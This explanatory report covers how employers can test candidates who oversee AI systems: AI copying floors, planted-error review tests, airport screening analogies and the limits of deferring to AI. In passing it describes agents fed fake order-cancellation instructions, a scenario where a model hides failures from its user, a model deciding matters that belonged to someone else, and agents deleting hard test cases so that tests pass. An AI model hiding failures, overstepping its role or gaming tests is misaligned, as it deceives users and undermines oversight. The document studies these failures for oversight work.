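Test designers normally estimate a guessing rate from the answers of real test takers. They can estimate the AI floor without test takers by repeatedly giving the question to the test's own model and marking its unedited replies, which are what a copier would submit.

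The number of repetitions needed depends on how likely it is that every run fails by chance. If the true floor were 0.10, each run would fail with probability 0.9, and the chance of seeing no passes would be 5.2% in 28 runs and 4.7% in 29. At the usual 95% confidence, it therefore takes at least 29 runs without a pass to show that the floor is below 0.10. Five runs without a pass show only that it is below 0.45, and ten show only that it is below 0.26.

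The designer also has to test the strongest low-effort strategy a candidate might think of. Each additional strategy adds another chance of a misleading result, so each one needs stronger evidence. Testing three strategies at the same overall confidence takes 39 clean runs each, or 117 for one question. The designer must also check that a careful user can earn full marks, because a question that nobody can answer also has a floor of zero.

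All of this has to happen again whenever the model changes. Even small changes to the test's wording can matter. In 9 of 10 runs on one of Peh and colleagues' questions, the model left in a fault that a careful person would have removed. After they added six facts to fill gaps in the background material, the fault appeared in only 4 of 10 runs. The edit made no difference to the human task, and a test writer would consider it harmless, but it sharply raised the chance that someone copying the model's answer would pass.

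The measured floor also applies only to the model on the test screen. A candidate at home can open a stronger one in another window, and then the floor is whatever that model scores. The employer can't know that score in advance or hold it constant between candidates.

### Seven hundred simulated copiers

Peh and colleagues applied the method to a test they were building, in which people from many professions do realistic tasks with an AI assistant. Over a week in October 2026 they saved about 700 runs of low-effort strategies with one commercial model. The most useful finding for anyone writing such a test is how many familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect on the copier:

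| What the designers tried | What the model did alone |
|---|---|
| Putting facts in a side panel or behind a button | Used them once pasted in; full marks in 5 of 5 runs on three tasks |
| Giving two figures that conflict | Noticed the conflict in 10 of 10 runs |
| Requiring a calculation with several steps | Got it right in 5 of 5 |
| Burying a rule in the materials | Followed it in 10 of 10 |
| Putting errors in a draft, with the source attached | Corrected them all, in 10 of 10 and 5 of 5 |
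| Adding pressure or disagreement | Took the careful course every time, on two tasks |

They also let an AI agent handle a stream of customer messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent issued no refunds and obeyed none of the fake instructions, even when its own instructions were only one line long. They had hoped to see whether candidates could instruct an agent well, but poor instructions did no harm.

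A different change did expose a weakness. One task required recognizing that a decision belonged to someone else. The model mostly passed the decision back to its owner, but when the designers deleted two sentences hinting at the issue, it recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 of 10 runs. Recognizing whose decision it is matters in oversight, where an evaluator might report that a safeguard failed and leave someone else to decide whether to delay the release. But the task tests whether a person can do this only as long as models keep making the mistake.

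Of the 16 questions in the main set, ten could screen out a candidate who simply copied from the AI, based on the work itself. Five relied entirely on follow-up questions that candidates answered without AI, and the designers had to run the last one without AI. They then judged the ten against the strongest low-effort strategies they could construct from the same runs, and only three worked in every condition. Three more could screen out someone who pastes once but not someone who relays each new message. The other four needed the follow-up questions.

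Most of the ten questions depended on a recurring fault in the model's answers, such as including a detail that a careful person would cut. Pasting the task in pieces or making a mechanical edit could remove the fault. A designer who tested only the plain copier would have approved seven questions that a copier who made slightly more effort could beat in at least some conditions.

The grading rules did better. In November the designers graded 155 runs by plain copiers on 12 questions, and only one reached the passing standard, on a version they have since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level, which is for work that is correct and safe but adds nothing, and 69 fell below it. This is good evidence that the laziest copiers fail the test, but the runs didn't include the stronger strategies that had beaten most of the ten questions. The designers had also revised earlier versions until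 this same model failed them, so the results look better than they would with a new model.

The test scores the finished work regardless of who drafted it, because the sender is responsible for it either way. Scores on checking tasks depend on both the errors a candidate catches and the correct statements they wrongly change. A serious failure, such as leaking private information, caps the result however good the rest is. Speed doesn't count, because a person who sends the AI's reply unread always finishes first. A candidate who doesn't use the AI at all fails, even with excellent work, because their work doesn't show how they use AI. That rule makes sense for a certificate in using AI, but an employer hiring overseers would have no reason to copy it.

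### Tasks that resist copying

The most robust questions made copying fail however good the model was. In one design, the candidate needs information that arrives during the task. Suppose an applicant for an evaluator's post has to summarize 300 test runs, and a model hid a failure from its user in 12 of them. After ten minutes, a message explains that 60 of the runs used an outdated scenario, including 9 of those 12. Excluding the outdated runs changes the rate from 4% to 3 in 240, or 1.25%. A candidate who pasted in the file at the start and returned the model's reply reports 4%. One who also pastes in the new message will probably get 1.25%, so the late information stops only copiers who don't pay attention to it.

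Another design requires an action that the copier doesn't take, such as choosing which of several AI tools may receive confidential data, or stopping an automated process. Peh and colleagues prove that such questions have a floor of zero, but only for strategies that submit everything before the new information arrives or never take the required action. An AI agent that controls the candidate's browser might read the late message and press the button itself. The design therefore works only on a computer where the candidate can't run such an agent.

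The third design is to turn the AI off after candidates have submitted their work and can no longer change it, then ask them a few short questions about it. In the example, the employer might ask which runs the summary leaves out and why the rate fell. Peh and colleagues count an answer as right if it correctly describes what the candidate submitted, even when the submission is wrong, because they have already marked the error in the work. This separates people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they submitted. A stronger model doesn't make these questions easier, because candidates answer them without it.

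Programming teachers have used the idea for years, and their results show that students can submit passing work they don't understand. *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites a study from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their code. AI seems to widen this gap between performance and understanding. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding assessment, compared with 0.69 for those without. Right afterwards, only 14 of the 29 who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 22 of the 26 who hadn't. Recalling a line is a stricter test than most employers need, since a good engineer may remember the design and forget the wording. But people who can't recall any of their code, like 7 of the AI users, would have trouble defending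 it.

Hiring professionals have come to value the same check. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) found that only 27% of those surveyed were very or extremely confident that they could tell AI-assisted work from a candidate's own skill in an interview. Some of those who had found a way to tell the difference asked candidates to explain their work, which respondents called "hard to fake, even with AI assistance".

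*Explain Your Code* describes a system in which a language model reads a student's program and asks three questions about it. The student types the answers in a recorded room with no supervisor present. The questions are a short, standardized version of the oral defense, and may avoid its main drawback, the time an interviewer spends reading each submission. An employer could examine many candidates this way.

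The questions can show that a candidate understands the work, but not that they could have produced it, because, as with an oral defense, someone who copied the AI's answer can prepare by studying it. This may be close to what the employer wants in a reviewer, whose job is to understand work that an AI produced. The AI also has to be off for the last ten minutes, so an employer who allows it for the main task still has to supervise that part.

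The results come from simulated strategies and simulated candidates. Nobody has yet validated them in the field or checked whether people who pass the test do better work. Peh and colleagues work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product. They have not released the transcripts because these contain questions still in use, so readers can check the formula but cannot verify the run counts.

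### Whether skill with AI is a separate trait

If the people who do best alone also always did best with AI, an employer could simply test them alone. The best data on this come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which reports an experiment using 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

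Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed the answers of 667 of these people. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI separately, adjusting for question difficulty. A model with two abilities predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was .34 (range .15 to .54). Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was .64 (range .48 to .79).

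The higher figure is probably the better guide, because three questions are a poor measure of what someone can do alone. If an employer picked the top 10% of applicants on a perfect test of unaided ability, the people chosen would average 1.12 standard deviations above the mean in ability with AI at a correlation of .64, and 0.60 at .34. Picking directly on ability with AI would give 1.755. An unaided test therefore finds many of the people who work well with AI, but also misses many.

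AI also narrowed the differences between people. The variance in ability was about 59% smaller with AI, and an advantage in unaided ability shrank by roughly half when people used it. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the second ability involves considering what the AI knows and what it needs to be told. They had language models rate each person's prompts for signs of this. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not significantly better alone. The link is modest, and a clear prompt may get a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's point of view. They acknowledge that their design can't show cause. They also make no claims about individuals, because they have too few answers from each person. Their study therefore supports the existence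 of the trait but doesn't provide a test for it.

Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's recommendation with an explanation, but couldn't ask the AI anything. On every question the AI got wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than those who worked alone. In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. A reviewer who must approve or reject finished AI work is closer to the situation in the older experiment. Scoring candidates on how fluently they converse with a chatbot may therefore measure the wrong skill for that job.

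### When the person subtracts

Chang and colleagues tested how well a model's score when working alone predicts the score people get when using it. Across questions, the correlation was only about .45, whereas they would have expected about .9 if people using the model performed just as it did alone. The two models' scores differed by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them.

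People using GPT-4o, the better model, were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. In more than 300 conversations, people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. The model had given them the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Usually they had rephrased the question and left something out, such as a number needed for the calculation.

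Riedl and Weidmann report, from the same experiment, that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. The two papers seem to have measured how well the models do alone in different ways. In Riedl and Weidmann's figures, the models are 32 points apart, while Chang and colleagues, who let the models answer freely, found a gap of 25 points. So whether a person appears to add anything can depend on how hard the researchers tried to get the best out of the AI alone.

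The AI floor is calculated as if anyone without the skill uses the best low-effort strategy, but in these results only 34% of the conversations followed the copier's pattern of pasting the question almost word for word and submitting the reply. Many people would have scored higher by copying. Job applicants have more at stake and can read advice online, so they are likely to find the best strategy sooner.

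In Riedl and Weidmann's figures, GPT-4o alone answered 71% of the questions correctly, and an item with a floor of 0.71 keeps only 17% of its information. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so a person could hardly improve on their answers but could still introduce mistakes.

### Contribution on real work

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and newer AI. The researchers recruited 93 American freelancers and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as building a spreadsheet or drafting a report. For each task, the freelancer worked with one of five AI agents. Two AI judges scored the finished work out of 100. The researchers modeled each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the person's skill and noise. Because most people worked with several agents, the researchers could estimate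 the two skills separately, much as a video game site rates players who change teams.

Workers in the top quarter of estimated skill beat the same agent working alone 74% of the time. Those in the bottom quarter did so only 27% of the time, so the agent would usually have done better without them. Most of this gap could be chance, because the researchers grouped the workers using the same sessions in which they counted the wins, and each worker had only about four sessions. If all the workers were equally skilled and their scores varied by luck as much as the agent's solo scores did, the luckiest quarter would still win about 68% of the time and the unluckiest about 32%.

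Other results suggest that some of the difference is real. Workers who said they were more familiar with language models had higher estimated skill, with a correlation of about .30. Sessions also scored higher when people showed more of the good habits on a list, but the number of messages they sent made no difference. Shao and colleagues caution against using the scores to screen workers.

Using more tasks would reduce the effect of luck on scores. If candidates' scores on any two tasks correlate at .2, the average of four tasks has a reliability of .50 and the average of ten has .71, where 1 would mean no luck. A correlation of .2 is not a pessimistic assumption, because performance on one realistic task is usually a weak guide to performance on the next. Ten half-hour tasks would take most of a working day, and the employer would also have to run the AI alone on each task to know what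 the candidate had added.

Asking candidates to rate their own skill is far easier, but it barely works. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which people rated their knowledge of AI and then took a test of it. The average correlation between ratings and test scores was .055, with a margin of error that included zero. All three studies came from one research program, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but they give no support for treating a confident self-assessment as evidence of skill.

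Knowledge tests are better than self-ratings, but they leave out much of what overseers of AI agents do. Someone can know how language models work and still give an agent more access than it needs, or accept its report that the checks have run as proof. Verí reviewed 24 studies and found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set of such skills, which includes setting an agent's permissions, recovering from its errors and reviewing its work independently.

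## Testing whether candidates catch AI's errors

Evaluators, code reviewers and auditors spend much of the day checking finished AI work for errors. An employer can test this skill directly by giving candidates AI work that contains known errors and seeing what they find. The work could be a code change, a summary of a drug trial or the log of an agent's actions.

The main advantage of asking candidates to find planted errors is that the task is part of the job, so the employer doesn't have to assume that skill at puzzles or memos carries over to reviewing. The employer also knows the right answers because it planted the errors, whereas nobody keeps a list of the flaws a reviewer misses at work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly describes monitoring as searching for cues to a problem and telling them apart from harmless features.

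If the test counted only the errors found, a candidate could do well by flagging everything. Peh and colleagues warn that a test scored this way "rewards suspicion", so their own checking tasks also include true statements that look surprising.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose candidates review 20 AI answers, 10 with an error and 10 without. Candidate A flags 9 of the errors and 6 of the correct answers. Candidate B flags 7 of the errors and 1 correct answer. A's hit rate (the share of errors flagged) is .90 and false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers flagged) is .60. B's rates are .70 and .10.

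Psychologists compare such people with signal detection theory. Each answer looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Correct answers vary in how suspicious they look, following a bell curve, and flawed answers follow a second bell curve that sits higher on the same scale. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ (d-prime). The reviewer also has a threshold, and flags whatever looks more suspicious than that. Sensitivity follows from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA:

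d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.90) is 1.282 and z(.10) is −1.282. For A, d′ is 1.282 − 0.253, or 1.03. For B, it is 0.524 + 1.282, or 1.81, so B is better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. A found more errors because A's threshold for flagging an answer is so low that even a typical correct answer exceeds it, while B flags an answer only if it looks more suspicious than 90% of correct ones.

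The percentage of right decisions can't separate the two qualities. B got 16 of the 20 right. A third candidate who flagged 9 errors and 3 correct answers would also get 16 right, with the same d′ as B but a lower threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, which mostly reports accuracy and so can miss a change in how much evidence people require.

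In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the screen always showed a customer review that revealed the problem. Together the models caught at least 99% of the errors, but one model, an extreme case, also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. That figure rose to 96% when the recommendations came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. People may react differently to such accounts, but an employer should still give every candidate the same accompanying material, because it may change how readily they flag a problem.

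### A thousand outputs with ten errors

Half of the items in the example contain an error, but errors are usually much rarer on the job. Suppose A and B each review 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and flag wrong and correct outputs at the same rates as before. A flags 9 errors and 594 correct outputs, for a total of 603. B flags 7 errors and 99 correct outputs, for a total of 106. About one in 67 of A's flags is right, compared with one in 15 of B's.

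A catches two more errors but also raises 495 more false flags. If a colleague needs ten minutes to clear each one, that is more than 40 hours of work per extra error caught. That much work may be reasonable if an error could send a customer's savings to the wrong account, but not if it would leave a clumsy sentence in an internal report.

The next table gives the total cost of reviewing the 1,000 outputs, counting the cost of clearing one false flag as 1.

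| Cost of one missed error | No reviewer | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 644 | 249 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 694 | 399 |
| 250 | 2,500 | 844 | 849 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,594 | 3,099 |

A becomes the better choice once a missed error is about 248 times as harmful as a false flag. If a missed error is less than 66 times as harmful, A does more harm than having no reviewer. The table may overstate A's value, because colleagues who receive 603 flags, of which only 9 are real errors, could stop reading them carefully.

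Even when errors are very costly, the employer might do better to hire B and ask for more flags. If B lowered the threshold far enough to catch 90% of errors, the theory predicts a false-alarm rate of 30%, so B would flag 306 outputs to find 9 errors, the same number as A. This assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) discuss evidence that such inspection tasks are better suited to an alternative measure, which gives the false-alarm term a weight of only 0.6. With this weight, B would have to flag 49% of correct outputs to catch 90% of the errors, and most of the advantage over A disappears. An employer could test which prediction is closer by running a second round in which it tells candidates that missed errors are very expensive.

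The right threshold also depends on the AI. The model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that people should accept more of an AI's advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and less when it is not. A candidate as suspicious as A might suit a weak AI but reject too much correct advice once the employer switches to a stronger one.

### Why ten planted errors are too few

The employer has learned less about A and B than the example suggests. Each candidate reviewed only ten errors and ten correct answers, so the gap of 0.78 between their d′ scores has a margin of error of about ±1.9 and could easily be luck. The employer would need roughly 60 items of each kind to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

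Similar candidates are harder still to separate. Suppose one would find 80% of errors in the long run and another would find 70%. On a test with ten errors, the weaker candidate has a 22% chance of finding more and an 18% chance of tying. With 100 errors, the weaker candidate's chance of doing at least as well falls to about 6%. Small tests also produce perfect scores, for which d′ is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors in the test, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. They correct false alarms in the same way.

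A candidate would need more than eight hours to review a hundred AI outputs at five minutes each. Testers can reduce the reading time by putting many errors into one long document and scoring each statement separately. But the results are then no longer independent, since a candidate who misunderstands how a drug works may miss four errors about it for the same reason. Using several medium-length documents on different subjects is a sensible compromise. Asking candidates how sure they are of each decision also helps, because confident and hesitant correct answers can then be scored differently.

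### What airports have learned

Airports have used similar tests for about two decades. Security screeners decide within seconds from an X-ray image whether a bag contains a weapon or a bomb. According to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them.

Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) describe one such test in *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening*. Applicants see 256 black-and-white X-ray images of bags for four seconds each. Half contain a gun or a knife, which most people recognize without training, and the images vary in how cluttered the bag is, how the weapon lies and how much other objects cover it. Among 86 working screeners, test scores correlated .41 with how well they detected fake threats on the job over 17 months. The likely range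 is wide, from about .22 to .57, but .41 is higher than the .33 that Sackett and colleagues estimated for work samples in general. The study also measured job performance directly from what screeners found rather than from a supervisor's opinion.

Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners an airport had hired using the test with 453 it had hired without it. About a year after joining, the first group did clearly better on a different X-ray test. The groups differed in other ways, including average age (35 and 49), but after the researchers allowed for age and experience, the method of selection still explained about 7% of the remaining differences in scores. The study did not assign applicants to the groups at random, and the researchers were evaluating a test they had developed. In the United States, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid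 Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) found that officers who did well on 72 simulated bags on a tablet were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint.

Airports continue the test after hiring. Software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of a small share of real bags and records whether the screener notices. As soon as the screener presses the button, the system reveals the fake, and the screener inspects the bag again without it.

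In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find how many a screener must see before the hit rate reliably measures how well that person detects them. A reliability of .7, enough for a first impression, required 93 fake threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of .9, which they consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, required between 357 and 728. By the formula they used, ten fake threats would give a reliability of only about .2. Job applicants probably differ more from one another than trained screeners do, which would make a short test somewhat more reliable for hiring.

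Reliability fell because screeners improved, or came to recognize the images. Once the average hit rate passed 90%, scores varied too little to tell good screeners from very good ones. A planted-error test for overseers would have the same problem if most candidates found nearly all the errors, so the employer should replace the easiest errors first.

Screeners' hit rates on fake threats also predicted how often they caught real prohibited items in covert tests. In 1,184 of these tests, people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of them. A screener one standard deviation above average on fake threats would catch roughly 85%. The relationship is moderate, and Buser and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of .31 in one dataset and none in another.

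The airport's data included no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. A screener could therefore raise their score by flagging more bags. European rules give them a reason to do so, since anyone whose hit rate is too low must retrain, though a long queue of passengers gives them a reason to flag fewer. An employer that plants errors in AI work can avoid this flaw by recording both hit and false-alarm rates from the start.

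### How well people catch AI's errors

An X-ray image takes seconds to judge and needs little reading, so these results may not carry over to text and code. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied a task closer to the overseer's job. They built an AI system that scores teaching videos and asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to check its scores. The participants first rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's score and explanation for each quality, such as factual accuracy or pacing, and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not say they had planted errors.

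Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. These rates give a d′ of 1.13, close to candidate A's, and a threshold about as high as B's. In the 1,000-output example, such a reviewer would raise about as many false alarms as B but catch only 4 or 5 of the ten errors. Participants caught 55% of the errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. They also noticed unjustified praise more often than unjustified criticism (51% against 40%).

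Dong and colleagues also used how strongly participants agreed with each score to calculate a measure that doesn't depend on each person's threshold for calling a score wrong. Participants agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Employers could calculate the same figure for each candidate from the confidence ratings described earlier.

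Participants clearly differed in how accurately they rated. When they worked without AI, the most accurate participant was off by 0.58 points on average from the group's consensus, and the least accurate by 1.00. It is harder to tell whether they differed as much in catching the AI's errors, because there were only 26 planted errors. That gives one person's catch rate a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so much of any spread between participants would be due to chance.

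Knowledge of the subject seems to matter a great deal. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI detected the mistake. Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) could check whether a cited article exists, but the paper argues that flawed reasoning goes unnoticed without expertise. It relies on students' own accounts, which can't reveal errors they never noticed. An employer should therefore plant errors in the field the person will actually review, and should not treat success at catching errors in legal summaries as evidence that a candidate can catch them in code.

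It is less certain whether a careful temperament predicts success. Rusconi, Ferri and colleagues (2015), in *XRIndex*, found that untrained people who described themselves as attentive to detail were better at spotting threats in X-ray images. Job applicants have an obvious reason to claim this trait, so the finding is more useful for research than for hiring. A short sample of the task would measure the same quality without relying on self-description.

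An employer shouldn't reject candidates for lacking a skill it can teach in a month. Hardmeier and colleagues argue that training teaches screeners what threats look like but improves their ability to find one in a cluttered bag much less, so their selection test concentrates on clutter. Nobody seems to have separated the skills needed for AI review in this way yet. People can probably be taught to recognize typical model failures, such as an invented source or a test that passes because the agent deleted the difficult case. An employer could explain several of these failures to all candidates before the selection test, so that it measures how well they search for errors and depends less on what they have already read.

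### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors can look artificial, and candidates may learn to recognize which errors were planted. Airport baggage screening has this problem too. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with fake threats, and the screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. Sometimes a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it.

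Flaws in the fake threat images had a small effect on screeners' scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that without badly aligned objects, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Objects that seemed to pass through others made no measurable difference. But screeners found a larger share of fake threats than of the real objects in covert tests, so a score on planted errors is better for comparing people than for predicting how many real errors they will catch.

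To plant errors in AI text, Peh and colleagues first told a model to state something false about the candidate's materials. It refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed that errors were being planted. They now let the model write an honest draft and use separate code to insert the errors. The code adds claims that the source doesn't support and removes relevant content, because earlier studies found both faults common in machine-written summaries.

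Real mistakes from the employer's own files would be more convincing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying past near misses, and having someone with enough time and resources establish the right answers for past cases. This slow evaluation is essential because a file of known mistakes contains only those that somebody found. A test built from it would leave out the subtle errors that everyone missed, which a new reviewer would be most valuable for catching. An expert who spent a day checking a random sample of approved work would find some of these.

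### Attention over months

A candidate who knows that a test contains errors will search hard for an hour, but on the job may approve several hundred sound outputs before meeting a bad one. In laboratory searches, people tend to answer faster and miss more targets when targets are rare, a problem that Fleck and Mitroff relate to finding tumors on X-rays and guns in luggage in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They found that people rarely missed rare targets when they could correct their answers, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see the target.

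*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020) also found that the frequency of threats changed screeners' thresholds. A candidate who catches 70% of errors when half the items are wrong may therefore catch fewer when only 1% are wrong. The employer could make errors rare in the test, but if 5% of outputs contained errors, a candidate would have to review 400 outputs to see 20 errors.

Fatigue within a single session seems to be a smaller problem. In the same study, screeners worked for 60 minutes without a drop in performance, although those who took breaks felt less distressed. A later field study, which the Swiss research center CASRA summarizes in its *News & Newsletter*, suggests that 30 to 40 minutes of continuous screening is feasible if officers can stop when their concentration fades. Neither result is much evidence about boredom after six months.

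The practical answer is to keep planting errors after hiring, as airports do with baggage screeners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad outputs to the work awaiting approval and tracking how many the reviewers catch. If a new reviewer handles 200 outputs a week and 3% of them are planted errors, the reviewer sees six a week and reaches 100 in about four months, which could fit within a probation period. Planted errors also make real problems feel less rare and give the reviewer regular feedback. The employer must withdraw any missed error before someone acts on it, which is easy for an image of a bag but harder for a change to a payments system.

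### Candidates who bring their own AI

A candidate at home can paste the material into a model and ask it to find the errors. In the simulations by Peh and colleagues, the model corrected every planted error when it had the source. The AI reviewers in the restaurant experiment also caught nearly all the planted errors. Scoring false alarms would expose a candidate who used the model that raised the most in that experiment. It would do little to expose a candidate with a better model, since the two strongest models there barely reacted to the accounts that misled the others.

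A planted-error test therefore needs supervision as much as a reasoning test does. It fits fairly well into a supervised hour, because candidates only have to read and mark material that the employer can print. An employer that expects reviewers to use AI can add a second part in which candidates see a model's list of suspected errors, some real and some false, and decide which to accept. The employer can also score this part by hits and false alarms.

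### Policy work, where experts disagree

A policy recommendation may have no agreed answer, unlike code, which can be checked for bugs, or a summary, which can be checked against its source. An employer can still test part of the skill with a flawed brief, because candidates who disagree about the recommendation can find the same faults. In the invented country described earlier, where two of three AI developers have reported no incidents, the candidate could receive a two-page brief that recommends inspecting those two. One error is a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, when the attached statute allows 15 days. Another is the claim that a month without reports proves concealment. The brief also includes a true statement that looks wrong, such as that the company with the most reports may have the best safety team.

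Dong and colleagues also had to choose their planted errors carefully. Their participants' independent ratings agreed only moderately, at .38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They discarded 8 of the 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The same filter would work for a brief. Test designers could show it to several experts and drop any fault that some of them still defend after hearing the case against it.

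The person who plants a fault should be able to point to the line in the materials that proves it, and the experts should judge that evidence rather than simply vote. In the biology video, a vote of the 12 participants would have marked a real error as correct. Peh and colleagues base their answer keys on this kind of evidence. When a marker is unsure, the test's owner makes a ruling and adds it to a written list of principles, so later markers treat similar answers alike.

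The employer needs a panel to score the recommendation itself. If two experts' scores correlate at about .38, the average of four experts' scores has a reliability of about .71. Four experts who spend 15 minutes on each memo from 20 finalists need 20 hours between them. All four should read every memo, so that no candidate is at a disadvantage for being assigned the strictest marker, and they should score all the memos independently before discussing any. A larger panel reduces the effect of luck but not of prejudices the experts share. If all four favor inspections, for example, they may mark down a good argument for a hotline. The employer should therefore choose experts who are known to disagree and have them score how well each memo handles the evidence against its own conclusion.

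Forecasts can be scored without the panel, because they are checked against what happens. The candidate gives probabilities for questions such as whether a regulator will publish a rule by a certain date. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The lowest average score is best.

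Luck also affects forecasting scores. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening. A candidate who says 80% every time should beat one who says 60%, but the second does better 9% of the time and ties 11% of the time. Real policy questions are often linked, so 20 of them may give only as much information as far fewer unrelated ones. Employers also can't wait months for outcomes while a candidate considers other offers. They could instead ask about events that have already happened but that few people heard about, and test candidates in a supervised room without a model that might know the answers. The score would still measure only how well someone judges what is likely, which is one part of deciding what a regulator should do.

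## Whether overseers need judgment independent of AI

Current AI models answer many questions of judgment better than most applicants. An employer could therefore stop testing how well candidates judge without AI and hire whoever gets the best results with it. It could go further and leave most checking to AI, with a few people to set goals and handle exceptions. The opposing view is that people who can't reach a sound conclusion without AI can't tell when to overrule it.

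In this dispute, independent judgment means being able to form a view without the AI's answer, and then to keep or change that view for good reasons. A person who has it may still use AI all day and agree with it almost every time.

### The case for selecting on results with AI

Overseers will have AI available when they make decisions, so the employer cares how well they decide with it. Riedl and Weidmann's results showed that unaided ability predicts this imperfectly, so an unaided test screens out some of the people who would do best in the job.

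People's own judgment can also make results worse. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

A simple calculation shows why a better AI leaves less room for a reviewer. Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right, H the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and FA the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer raises accuracy only if

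(1 − p) × H > p × FA

Candidate B in the planted-error example flagged 70% of errors and 10% of correct answers. If every flag reverses the answer, B raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than 87.5% of the time. With an AI that gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, B corrects 35 errors but makes 95 correct answers wrong. For the graders in Dong and colleagues' study, who caught fewer errors than B at the same false-alarm rate, the AI's accuracy would have to be below about 81%.

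This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but in oversight some mistakes usually do more harm than others. If letting an error through does 100 times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, B is worth having until the AI is right about 99.86% of the time. A flagged answer also usually gets a second look, which saves many of the correct answers flagged by mistake. The argument for deferring to AI is therefore strong for routine work where errors do little harm, and much weaker for a change to a payments system.

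The experiments in the meta-analysis used older AI systems. Current models beat people on more tasks, so if the same pattern holds, a reviewer who overrules them freely should do more damage than before. Newer results are mixed. In *CollabSkill*, which used more recent agents, the best freelancers working with an agent usually beat that agent working alone and the worst usually didn't, though luck could explain most of the difference between the two groups. An employer who selects on joint performance would at least be trying to find the better group.

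### Leaving most of the checking to AI

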